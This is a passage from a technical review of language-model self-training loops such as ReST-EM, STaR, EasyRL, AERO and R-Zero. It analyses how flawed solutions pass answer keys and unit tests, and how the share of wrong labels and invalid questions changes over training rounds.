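$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_c) + \log\frac{1}{s}.$$

The first term is zero when $q = p_c$, the distribution that ReST-EM's E-step chooses, so this choice changes the model less than any other way of getting the problem right every time. The second term is the same whatever the source of the solutions. It is 0.7 for a problem the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time, so learning hard problems takes the model further from where it started.

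Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Those figures use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula, though in the small experiment the formula's direction predicted forgetting almost as well. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52. Their Llama-3.2-1B model moved less when trained on its own MMLU solutions than on a larger model's, yet it forgot more.

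### Model size, restarting and the choice of test

Several loops improved on their training task without a broad loss elsewhere, which makes the fall on algebra harder to interpret.

| Loop | Model size | Each round starts from | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, supervised | 7 billion | Previous model | GSM8K | MATH algebra | Fell |
| Wu and colleagues, alternating | 70 billion | Previous model | GSM8K | MATH | Rose |
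| Yeom and colleagues, EpiCaR | 1 to 8 billion | Previous model | MATH | GSM8K | Rose |
| Chen and colleagues, new samples each pass | 1.5 and 7 billion | Previous model | Instructions or MMLU | Several other tasks | Little or no drop |
| Singh and colleagues, ReST-EM | PaLM 2-L | Base model | MATH | Big-Bench Hard | No major decline |

The evidence that model size matters comes from Wu and colleagues' runs, in which the alternating method lowered Mistral-7B's transfer accuracy and raised LLaMA-2-70B's. But they trained the larger model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and this may have prevented a loss. Small models also had no broad loss in the other loops, so small size alone can't be enough to cause one.

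Continuing from the previous model cannot explain the broad loss either, since most of the loops without such a loss did that too. Restarting from the base model each round has a drawback in theory, because the base model then trains on a later model's solutions instead of its own. This drawback seems to be small in practice. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions produced by online reinforcement learning, and those models forgot little, either about as much as the models trained online or slightly more.

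The choice of test fits the pattern better. EpiCaR trained on competition problems and tested on easier grade-school ones, and ReST-EM transferred well in the same direction. Wu and colleagues trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, where habits learned from short solutions are most likely to hurt. But preference learning from the same starting point improved results on the same algebra test, so moving to harder problems doesn't always lower scores.

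The amount of training may also matter. Wu and colleagues describe no cap on the number of solutions per problem. After the first round, Mistral-7B's samples on GSM8K test problems were correct 63% of the time. If it did equally well on the training problems, the average problem would have contributed about 31 solutions to the next round, and the model would have trained on that problem about 94 times over three passes. ReST-EM kept at most ten solutions per problem. Yeom and colleagues' STaR runs, which also showed no fall in accuracy on GSM8K, changed the three Llama models' MATH accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and training with so little effect is unlikely to cause much forgetting.

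## How flawed solutions pass the correctness check

Many flawed solutions get into the training data because an answer key checks only the final answer and unit tests run a program on only a few inputs.

### Guesses, cancelling errors and unused steps

Guessing matters most when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer with probability $a$ and otherwise picks at random among $m$ options. The key accepts every sound solution and one guess in $m$, so the flawed share of the accepted solutions is

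$$\frac{(1-a)/m}{a+(1-a)/m}=\frac{1-a}{1-a+ma}.$$

| Chance of sound reasoning | 2 options | 5 options | 100 plausible numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 43% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 8% |

Hard multiple-choice questions are therefore the worst case. The share of passing solutions that are flawed can be higher than random guessing would produce, because bad reasoning often beats chance. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, Zelikman and colleagues note that simple rules, such as preferring the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% accuracy without any reasoning. If a model reasons soundly 40% of the time and is right 30% of the time otherwise, 31% of its passing solutions are flawed, compared with 23% if it guessed randomly.

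A flawed solution is less likely to reach the right answer by luck when the answer is a number, but it can if two errors cancel. In the pencil problem (3 boxes of 4 pencils, 2 given away), the flawed solution counted only two boxes, which made the total 4 too low, then added 2 instead of subtracting 2, which raised it by 4. Errors rarely cancel exactly, though the small numbers in grade-school problems make it more likely.

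A false statement can also pass because the answer does not depend on it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model trained by expert iteration. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days? The model's solution has two steps:

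1. He goes out 3 times and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are "2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.

The answer, 12, is correct, and so is the multiplication in the second step, but the reason given for it is nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues found a more serious version of this flaw on CommonsenseQA. The model stated that the answer must have the property named in the question, then asserted that its chosen option had that property without explaining why.

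### What human graders found

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain major mistakes on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For each training method, human raters looked for the first major mistake in the model's solutions to 200 test problems where its final answer was correct. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach a correct solution.

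Some models started from five worked examples in the prompt, and others started from fine-tuning on human solutions. Expert iteration then ran for five rounds, with 96 samples per problem, and the researchers kept the best round. They also trained two judges. They trained the answer judge to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would match the answer key, and used human labels to train the step judge to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In some runs, they selected the training solutions with a judge instead of the answer key. At test time, they picked one of 96 solutions by majority vote or with a judge.

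| Training | Picks the test solution | Flawed, among right answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted start, expert iteration with key | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with key | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) | 20.2% |
| Prompted start, expert iteration with key | Answer judge | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
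| Human solutions only | Answer judge | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions only | Step judge | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with key | Answer judge | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) | 14.2% |
| Prompted start, expert iteration with answer judge | Answer judge | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with answer judge | Answer judge | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |
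| Human solutions, then expert iteration with step judge | Step judge | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

The ranges show how much the raters disagreed. The low figure includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high figure includes those in which either did. For the model in the first row, the raters disagreed on almost a quarter of the solutions, so it isn't always clear whether a solution is flawed.

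The model trained only on its own answer-checked solutions produced flawed reasoning more often than the one trained on human solutions (19.8% against 11.4%), although the two got nearly the same number of answers right. With 200 solutions each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But adding expert iteration after training on human solutions only moved the rate from 11.4% to 12.1%, well within the noise. This suggests that the starting model matters more than expert iteration does. Uesato and colleagues cite a rate of 14.0% for PaLM 540B, a larger model that was prompted but not fine-tuned.

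The rate of flawed solutions could well be higher in the training data than in these test solutions. In the rows without a judge, a solution entered the sample only if its answer was the most common of 96, which favours problems the model can solve reliably. A training round also accepts a solution that reached the correct answer by luck, even if it was the only one of 96 to do so.

The answer judge sharply reduced the share of flawed solutions, even though it was trained on labels for final answers, not individual steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a good step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally, but they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

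A later method relies on the same effect. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) criticise self-training methods for assuming that a right answer implies right reasoning, and train a classifier to judge the reasoning instead. But they label each training example "true" if its final answer matches the key. The classifier can therefore learn to reject a flawed solution that reaches the right answer only if that solution resembles ones that reach wrong answers.

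### Audits of newer models

Models have improved greatly since 2022 and now make fewer mistakes on grade-school problems. Audits in 2025 moved to harder mathematics and still found correct answers with flawed reasoning.

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) audited eight models, marking the answer and its justification separately. The two marks mostly agreed, with several exceptions. On one problem, Gemini 2.0 Pro, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all reached the right answer, but none of them justified it correctly.

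Two audits classified the mistakes in olympiad solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people annotated the reasoning step by step, and most of the flaws were logical fallacies and guessing. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that invented facts were the most frequent fallacy in four of the models. Proof by example (checking a few cases and claiming the general result) and trial and error were more frequent in solutions that included a final answer.

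That pattern makes sense for problems such as "find all whole numbers with this property". Trying small numbers often reveals the answer, while proving that there are no others is the hard part, so an answer key tests only the easy part. These rates are not directly comparable with those on GSM8K, because olympiad graders expect a proof and mark down solutions that lack justification. The audits examined models from early 2025 or before, and the strongest current models may do better.

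Human grading is too slow for a loop that accepts tens of thousands of solutions per round. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model as the grader, prompted to find the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is correct. This makes it practical to audit every round, but it adds the model's own grading mistakes.

### Programs that pass weak tests

A program passes if it gives the right output on every test input. A faulty program that is right on 80% of inputs passes five independent tests 33% of the time and 21 tests about 1% of the time. One that is right on 95%, because it fails only in some unusual case, passes five tests 77% of the time and 21 tests 34% of the time. Real tests are less effective than this, since several may cover similar cases.

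*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, includes estimates of how often flawed solutions pass the correctness check. For each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Faulty programs among those that passed |
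|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% |

The 60% rate for APPS comes from only 50 programs, so its standard error is about 7 points, but the rate is clearly high. It supports the idea that weak tests, not the overfitting that Singh and colleagues suspect, caused the fall in ReST-EM's APPS scores. A model trained on faulty programs would learn to handle common inputs but fail on unusual ones. The official test problems would expose more of those failures because each has about four times as many tests as a training problem.

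The 60% rate does not carry over to the ReST-EM data. The AlphaCode researchers drew 10,000 samples per APPS problem. If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, at least one of 10,000 samples will do so 63% of the time, compared with only 0.6% of the time for the 64 samples of a ReST-EM round. The ReST-EM experiments also used more capable models and problems from the easiest tier, which should lower the rate further. But the training problems had fewer tests, which would raise it, so the rate in the ReST-EM data could be much lower than 60% or still substantial.

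The first round's programs had passed the same tests as the second round's, and training on them raised the score by several points. If faulty programs were the reason the second round did harm, that round's programs would need to have been faulty more often or in more damaging ways.

Running the accepted programs from both ReST-EM rounds on better tests would show how many were faulty. "Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" makes such tests by randomly changing existing inputs, for example by raising a number or swapping characters, and keeps a new input only if 30 correct programs all give the same output on it. In the validation and test sets, it also drops problems whose tests all expect the same output, because a program that always prints one answer, such as "YES", could pass them. These tests would not catch everything, since 42% of the passing CodeContests programs were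 still correct but too slow.

### Working backwards from the answer

Rationalization weakens the check in a different way. The model sees the correct answer before it writes the reasoning, so it can end with that answer whatever it writes in between. In the formula for guessing, this is the case $m=1$, where the check removes nothing and the flawed share stays at $1-a$. Because STaR uses rationalization only on problems the model has just failed, $a$ is also likely to be low. The result can look like Phan and colleagues' house-sale example, in which the model calculates a loss but reports the correct profit.

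Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM because of such solutions, but they don't report how often they occur. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike describe a concrete case in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*. They used AdaSTaR with rationalization added to train a 30-billion-parameter model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. When given the correct label and asked to explain it, the model often wrote that the answer had been provided and that the correct answer was therefore "malicious".

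A model trained on such text learns to cite a hint that it will not have later. To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues used a detailed prompt that told the model to analyse the evidence and never mention having seen the label. A larger model then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how much it read like independent analysis, and they kept those that scored 3 or higher.

This removes the obvious failures, but the judge mainly checks for signs that the writer knew the answer. An explanation can earn a 3 by examining several fields of the alert with specific values, even if those values don't support the verdict. The fix may therefore favour explanations that reason backward from the answer without showing it. Validation accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.7% over 25 rounds, but that gain comes from the whole loop, so it doesn't show whether the rationalizations helped.

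Rationalization did help in the original STaR experiments. On CommonsenseQA, it supplied solutions to 8.5% of the training questions and raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, it supplied only 0.5%, and accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%. The benefit of adding hard questions can evidently outweigh the harm from some bad explanations. Without figures from Singh and colleagues, it is hard to say why they judged this tradeoff differently, though their models could already solve many more problems unaided.

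### How much harm flawed solutions do

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested the harm most directly in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. In their task, PrOntoQA, the model is given a list of statements, such as "every dog is a mammal" and "Sam is a dog", and must decide whether a further claim is true or false. Deriving the answer takes one to five inferences, but a guess is right half the time.

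The tool LogicGuide connects a language model to a theorem prover. The model first translates the problem's statements into formal logic. Whenever it then draws a formal conclusion, LogicGuide restricts it to conclusions that follow from those statements. A solution counts as certified if the formal inferences lead all the way to the answer. If the model stops partway and guesses, the answer may be right, but the solution is not certified.

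Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, which attempted 200 problems. They compared three versions on new problems:

- Without the tool, training on all solutions with right answers brought no meaningful improvement.
- With the tool, training on all solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round.
- With the tool, training only on certified solutions raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

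The unguided version failed because so many of its training solutions were guesses. If a model either reasons soundly or guesses, 60% accuracy on true-or-false questions means it reasons soundly only 20% of the time, and two-thirds of its accepted solutions are guesses. But the unguided version also differs from the other two in how the model writes its solutions, so comparing the second and third versions is a better test. They differ only in the filter, and the one with the stricter filter did better with less data. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to use the tool to the end instead of giving up.

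In a follow-up experiment, Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to such logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from exams for law and business schools. Accuracy was 65% when the model had written the training solutions with LogicGuide and 58.3% when it had written them without it. The original model scored 52.5%, so training on the less reliable solutions still improved accuracy, but by a smaller amount.

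The GSM8K results are less clear. Starting from human solutions, Uesato and colleagues ran one loop that trained on a random correct solution to each problem and another that trained on the solution the answer judge scored highest. With greedy decoding, the first model got 35.0% of test problems wrong and the second 31.2%, so choosing solutions by their apparent quality worked better than checking the answer alone. But the model from the loop with the step judge, which was trained on human labels of correct reasoning, still got 34.4% wrong. That loop also built its solutions differently, choosing the best of 96 candidates for each step, so its result is weak evidence about the value of cleaner reasoning in general.

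On a transfer test of pre-algebra problems from MATH, all the models in the comparison got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of training. If flawed solutions had badly damaged mathematical ability, the model with the 19.8% rate should have done noticeably worse than the others.

Some evidence also suggests that answer-checked training improves reasoning overall. Zelikman and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations for CommonsenseQA questions that both the original model and the STaR model had answered correctly. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation higher. In the same project, though, when the model's arithmetic solutions were sampled at higher temperatures, the written calculations gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

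These results fit together if the harm depends on what a flawed solution teaches. A model that imitates the face-mask solution still learns to multiply by the number of days. Imitating a lucky guess teaches it nothing it can use on the next question, where the same guess would be wrong half the time. This would explain why flawed solutions ruined training on true-or-false puzzles but did little visible damage on GSM8K. It also fits AdaSTaR's large loss on the cause-and-effect questions when trained without its limit on hard problems.

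Some flawed reasoning raises scores, so watching for a drop in test scores would not reveal it. Before training their model, Khanna and colleagues used an automatic search to improve its prompt. When the search rewarded only accuracy, it produced rigid numerical cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign whenever the file was common enough, and reached 87.5% accuracy on validation data. When a judge also rewarded balanced reasoning, accuracy was only 72.0%. The researchers chose the less accurate prompt because the cut-offs had exceptions and gave analysts no useful explanation.

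### Proof checkers

A proof checker catches most of these flaws. Lean, which OptProver used, rejects guesses, errors that cancel out and unsupported claims. A proof may still contain valid but unnecessary steps, but these do not make the conclusion less certain.

The main remaining way for a flawed solution to pass is through an error in translating the problem into formal statements. A checker guarantees that a conclusion follows from the formal statements, but not that they match the original problem. In Poesia and colleagues' experiments, models using LogicGuide formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had dropped a "not" while translating. More often, a bad translation led to no conclusion at all, for instance when the model wrote "sees" in one statement and "see" in another and the prover treated them as unrelated.

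An answer key would catch those wrong answers. But a solution with a faulty translation can pass both checks if it still reaches the right answer, and the 1.6% does not include such solutions. Loops such as OptProver's avoid this risk during training because the problems are already in Lean before the first round. Any mistranslation then comes from whoever prepared the problems, and the loop cannot make it worse.

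The guarantee covers only problems that someone can state formally. Poesia and colleagues could not apply LogicGuide directly to the ReClor questions, because it is often unclear how to put them into formal logic.

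## Whether the share of flawed training data grows over rounds

If a check lets some flawed solutions through, their share of the training data can rise, fall or stay the same from one round to the next. The direction depends on how often flawed and sound reasoning pass the check, and on which problems enter the data.

### The odds of flawed reasoning

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any particular experiment. Suppose a language model reasons either soundly or badly. Sound reasoning passes the check with probability $c$, which is below 1 because of slips in arithmetic, and bad reasoning passes with probability $g$. A share $f_t$ of the model's samples in round $t$ is flawed, and after fine-tuning the model reasons badly exactly as often as the accepted solutions did. Then

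$$\frac{f_{t+1}}{1-f_{t+1}} = \frac{g}{c}\cdot\frac{f_t}{1-f_t}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of flawed reasoning by $g/c$, which is one quarter when $c = 0.8$ and $g = 0.2$. If 30% of the model's samples are flawed initially, about 10% of the solutions accepted in the first round are flawed, and about 3% of those accepted in the second. Repeating the loop would therefore reduce the share of flawed solutions in the training data, even though the check does not cover the reasoning.

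The odds grow if bad reasoning passes more often than sound reasoning. This could happen once a model has memorized the answers to its training problems, because it can then end any argument with the right number. Then $g = 1$, and if careful calculations still go wrong a fifth of the time, the ratio is 1.25. A flawed share of 10% would reach about 25% after five rounds. So a check that lowers the flawed share in early rounds could let it rise in later ones.

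In the ideal version of ReST-EM, by contrast, the flawed share of the accepted solutions to a problem never changes, because the model reproduces whole texts and a text that passed the check once will pass again. The odds formula assumes instead that the model learns a habit of guessing, so it makes new guesses in the next round and the check rejects most of them. Real fine-tuning probably teaches some of both, so the flawed share should change more slowly than the odds formula predicts.

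### When harder problems enter the data

The odds formula applies to a fixed set of problems, but later rounds bring in harder ones, whose accepted solutions are more often flawed. The overall share of flawed solutions can then rise even while the share falls for every kind of problem, as in this invented example with 1,000 accepted solutions per round.

| | Solutions to easy problems | Flawed | Solutions to hard problems | Flawed | Flawed overall |
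|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 900 | 4% | 100 | 40% | 7.6% |
| Round 2 | 600 | 3% | 400 | 30% | 13.8% |

The model reasons better in round two on both easy and hard problems, yet it trains on nearly twice as many flawed solutions. Researchers need to test every round's model on the same problems to find out whether it has become worse, and examine the data each round used to find out what it learns from. In at least one published loop, these two measurements moved in opposite directions.

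### What answer-key experiments have measured

None of the main experiments on answer-key loops counted the flawed solutions in each round's training data. Singh and colleagues give no such count for ReST-EM, and Koh and colleagues examined only one round. Zelikman and colleagues come closest. They noticed that the written calculations deteriorated at higher sampling temperatures, but they give no figures.

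Uesato and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 11.4% of correct answers before expert iteration and 12.1% after. If the odds of flawed reasoning had grown by a factor of 1.25 per round, three rounds would have raised the rate to about 20%. If the odds had fallen to a quarter each round, two rounds would have cut the rate to below 1%. Neither prediction fits, because with 200 graded solutions per model, the standard error of each rate is only about 2.3 percentage points.

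That is some evidence that the flawed share stays roughly level on easy mathematics when a model starts from human solutions. However, the graded solutions came from the test set, and the second figure is for the best of up to five rounds, so it is unclear how many rounds produced it.

Audits of successive rounds are rare partly because they need many graded solutions. An audit needs nearly 700 solutions from each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flawed share from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 solutions per round, the share would have to rise from 10% to about 25% for the same chance of detection.

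### How wrong labels reinforce themselves

Most of the round-by-round measurements come from self-labelled loops, because comparing a label with a reference answer is easier than judging a chain of reasoning. The setting differs, though, because most of these loops use reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on accepted samples, and in some the model writes the problems as well as the labels.

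Majority voting, unlike an answer key, accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one whenever the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and votes with 11 samples. If it solves a problem 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and training on the label usually raises the solve rate. If it solves a problem 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, and training usually lowers the solve rate.

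Voting therefore tends to make the model more consistent on each problem, whether its usual answer is right or wrong. Label accuracy over a set of problems improves only if learning from the correctly labelled problems also helps the model solve the others. Accuracy can fall because the model gets worse at the same problems or because it moves on to problems where its majority answers are less reliable.

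### EasyRL: a better model with worse training labels

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one loop. Their method, EasyRL, starts with reinforcement learning on 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers. The model then labels 18,000 harder problems whose answers the researchers withhold. It attempts each problem twice and accepts the answer if both attempts agree. For the 30% of remaining problems with the lowest measured uncertainty, the model chooses among its proposed answers or solves the problem again. EasyRL leaves the rest for the next round.

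After each round of training, the researchers had the new model relabel both the whole pool and the problems still waiting. All the problems came from a dataset with known answers, so the researchers could check the labels without relying on another language model's solutions. The table shows label accuracy for both sets in the three rounds. The two measurements are the same in round one because no problem had left the pool yet.

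| Model | Whole pool, rounds 1 to 3 | Problems not used before, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9%, 37.1%, 38.3% | 31.9%, 24.7%, 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1%, 46.0%, 46.5% | 41.1%, 29.5%, 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.7%, 24.4%, 25.3% | 17.7%, 18.4%, 13.9% |

All three models got better at labelling the full pool. But each round trained only on the original 2,000 problems and newly selected ones, and the labels on the new problems became much less accurate over the rounds. EasyRL had already removed the problems the model was most certain about, so later rounds used those it had been least certain about. The decline came from the choice of problems, but a researcher who looked only at the training labels could easily have concluded that the model was getting worse.

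Yu and colleagues do not specify whether these percentages cover every problem considered or only those selected for training. If they cover only the selected problems, about 86% of the new labels in round three were wrong for every model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five mathematics benchmarks still rose from 46.6% to 50.6% in that round. Most of the rise came from two very small tests, where the model solved six more problems in total. On the three larger tests, the average rose by only half a point.

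The wrong labels did no visible harm, but there is little sign that they helped. The 2,000 problems with true answers stayed in the data throughout and may have prevented harm. When the researchers trained the smallest model for five rounds, its average score levelled off at 40.4% in round four and fell to 39.5% in round five. They suggest that noise from wrong labels may have accumulated. That is possible, but the model's MATH score was still rising, and the drop came mainly from two problems on a 40-problem test.

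### AERO: labels on problems the model writes

EasyRL uses a fixed pool of problems, but in *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) the model also writes 1,000 new problems each round, mostly in mathematics and physics. It writes 16 solutions to each problem and keeps only the problems on which its answers disagree moderately.

AERO takes the two most common answers and asks the model to solve the problem again, assuming each in turn is wrong. It accepts a label only if the two new attempts agree, rather than using the majority answer as the label. The model then trains on solutions marked good or bad according to these labels, using KTO, a form of preference learning that doesn't need pairs of solutions. Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of both AERO's labels and majority-answer labels for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

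| Label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (comparison only) | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| AERO's label (used in training) | 72.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 50.9% |

Accuracy fell substantially for both, though less for AERO's labels. The model's average over nine benchmarks rose from 45.7% before training to 48.5% at its best. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling label accuracy to harder problems, which fits the model's improvement. But unlike Yu and colleagues, they did not have each round's model label the same set of problems, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

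Agreement between samples also became a less reliable sign of correctness. Every round labels only problems where disagreement between samples falls within the same range. If the audit was also limited to such problems, the votes were about as divided in round five as in round one, but the majority answer was right only half as often.

Some of the apparent decline may come from the audit. The new problems had no known answers, so Gao and colleagues used answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead. If 70% of the labels were right in every round but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 100% to 80%, the measured accuracy would drop from 70% to about 56%, assuming the two models made different mistakes. Problems with missing or contradictory conditions would also distort the measurement, because they have no correct answer for DeepSeek-R1 to supply.

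The advantage of AERO's labels over majority voting may also be smaller than it looks. AERO discards a problem when the two new attempts disagree. If the audit counted only the remaining problems, some of the advantage would come from discarding doubtful ones. AERO's labels still worked better for training, since replacing them with majority answers lowered the best benchmark average from 48.5% to 46.9%.

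### R-Zero: when the questions themselves go wrong

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that questions with no answer became common in R-Zero, a self-labelled method from 2025. Any label for such a question is wrong. R-Zero trains two copies of a model in turn with GRPO. One copy, the questioner, writes mathematics problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem several times, and its majority answer becomes the label.

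In R-Zero, the questioner earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree with the majority answer. This should favour problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but it also rewards questions that are unclear enough to produce different answers. R-Zero then trains the solver on questions where between 30% and 80% of the answers agree with the majority.

Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether they were valid, meaning complete, consistent and solvable with a clear answer. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The standard error of each share is about 3 points, so the fall is too large to be explained by chance. In a larger collection of R-Zero's training questions, the most common faults were contradictory conditions, problems without a solution and ambiguous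 wording.

The agreement filter made the training data worse. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. A plausible reason is that the filter rejects questions on which the solver's answers nearly always agree, which probably include clear questions that the solver can answer.

#### Did the invalid questions do harm?

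Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with the same settings on two versions of a dataset of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The results were similar early in training and then diverged. The final averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were 46.54% with the original questions and 49.91% with the repaired ones.

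The untrained model scored 46.17%, so training on the original version ended with almost no gain. The comparison is good evidence that invalid questions contributed to R-Zero's decline, but it combines two effects, because the repair both removed 507 harmful questions and added 507 usable ones. Training a third copy of the model on only the 766 valid questions would show how much of the difference came from the removal.

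#### Worse questions and a worse solver

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's benchmark average peaked at 49.10% in round three and then fell to 34.60%, well below the untrained model's score. The benchmark problems stayed the same across rounds, so the drop means the solver got worse at them.

The accuracy of its labels fell much further. In round ten, the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid, which fits two right answers out of 97. The solver could still solve a fair number of ordinary benchmark problems then, so its decline explains only part of the fall. The questions must also have moved to areas where its usual answers were wrong.

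Repetition among the questions may have contributed. The five most common types of question made up 17% of the solver's training data in the first round and 69% by the fifth. If most questions share one structure, one mistake about that structure can make most of the labels wrong. R-Zero penalizes questions for similar wording, but this did little to prevent the repetition. Its clustering method split the most common type into 22 groups, so each group received only a small penalty.

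The share of valid questions did not fall steadily. It was 49.0% in round ten, higher than in round five, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The round with the worst label accuracy was therefore not the one with the lowest share of valid questions.

#### R-Quest's attempt to prevent the decline

Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions. During the loop, the questioner loses reward when most of the solver's nine replies to a question are "INVALID". It also gets no reward for a new question if a copy of the base model judges it to be of the same type as any of eight others.

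With R-Quest, 88.0% of the questions were valid in round one and between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten. The benchmark average was highest in round ten, at 51.92%. Without the validity feedback, performance collapsed in the late rounds. Without the novelty feedback, it declined only mildly and stayed above the base model, so controlling invalid questions seems to have mattered more than novelty.

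The audit of R-Quest's questions is less independent than it appears, because the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, had also labelled the questions that taught the solver to recognize invalid ones. R-Quest may therefore have learned to write questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judges valid, including any it misjudges. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the audit's judgements. GPT-5.6-Sol's labels also gave the loop outside help at the start.

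By round ten, the solver rejected 86% of invalid questions in a separate test set, but its overall score implies that it also rejected about 40% of valid ones. Even R-Quest's majority answers were right on only 54.69% of valid questions in round ten. Its benchmark scores held up although almost half of these labels were wrong, which suggests that a loop can tolerate many wrong labels if their accuracy does not collapse.

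### Labels built from smaller answers

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that are closer to expert iteration, because each round uses supervised fine-tuning on data that the model helped to produce. To label a hard problem, the model solves smaller parts of it, and a rule combines the answers. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer the full problem in one go, and the next round moves on to longer problems.

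Such a label can be wrong because the model got a part wrong or because the rule is faulty. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong labels, $\epsilon$ the share with at least one wrong part, and $\xi$ the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. Then

$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi.$$

The errors can be traced to their source. Shin and colleagues compared the labels with reference answers, so no language model had to judge them. They did this after training and never used the results to select data. The table shows how many labels were right in the first and last rounds. Rows without a filter include every label.

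| Task | Problems in first and last rounds | Right labels, first round | Right labels, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no filter | Up to 9 and up to 23 digits | 39.1% | 16.5% |
| Addition, filtered | Up to 9 and up to 23 digits | At least 97.6% | At least 97.6% |
| Longest run of a symbol, no filter | Up to 20 and up to 83 symbols | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Longest run of a symbol, filtered | Up to 20 and up to 83 symbols | At least 98.8% | At least 98.8% |
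| Routes through connected rooms | 2 rooms and 2 to 13 rooms | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Chains of text-processing commands | 2 and 4 commands | 91.2% | 69.7% |

#### Errors from the rule

In the addition task, the rule splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and joins the results. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, because 60 + 45 = 105 and the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Later rounds use longer sums, which have more places where a carry can cross between blocks, so more of the labels are wrong. Almost all of the wrong labels came from this fault rather than from the model's own arithmetic errors.

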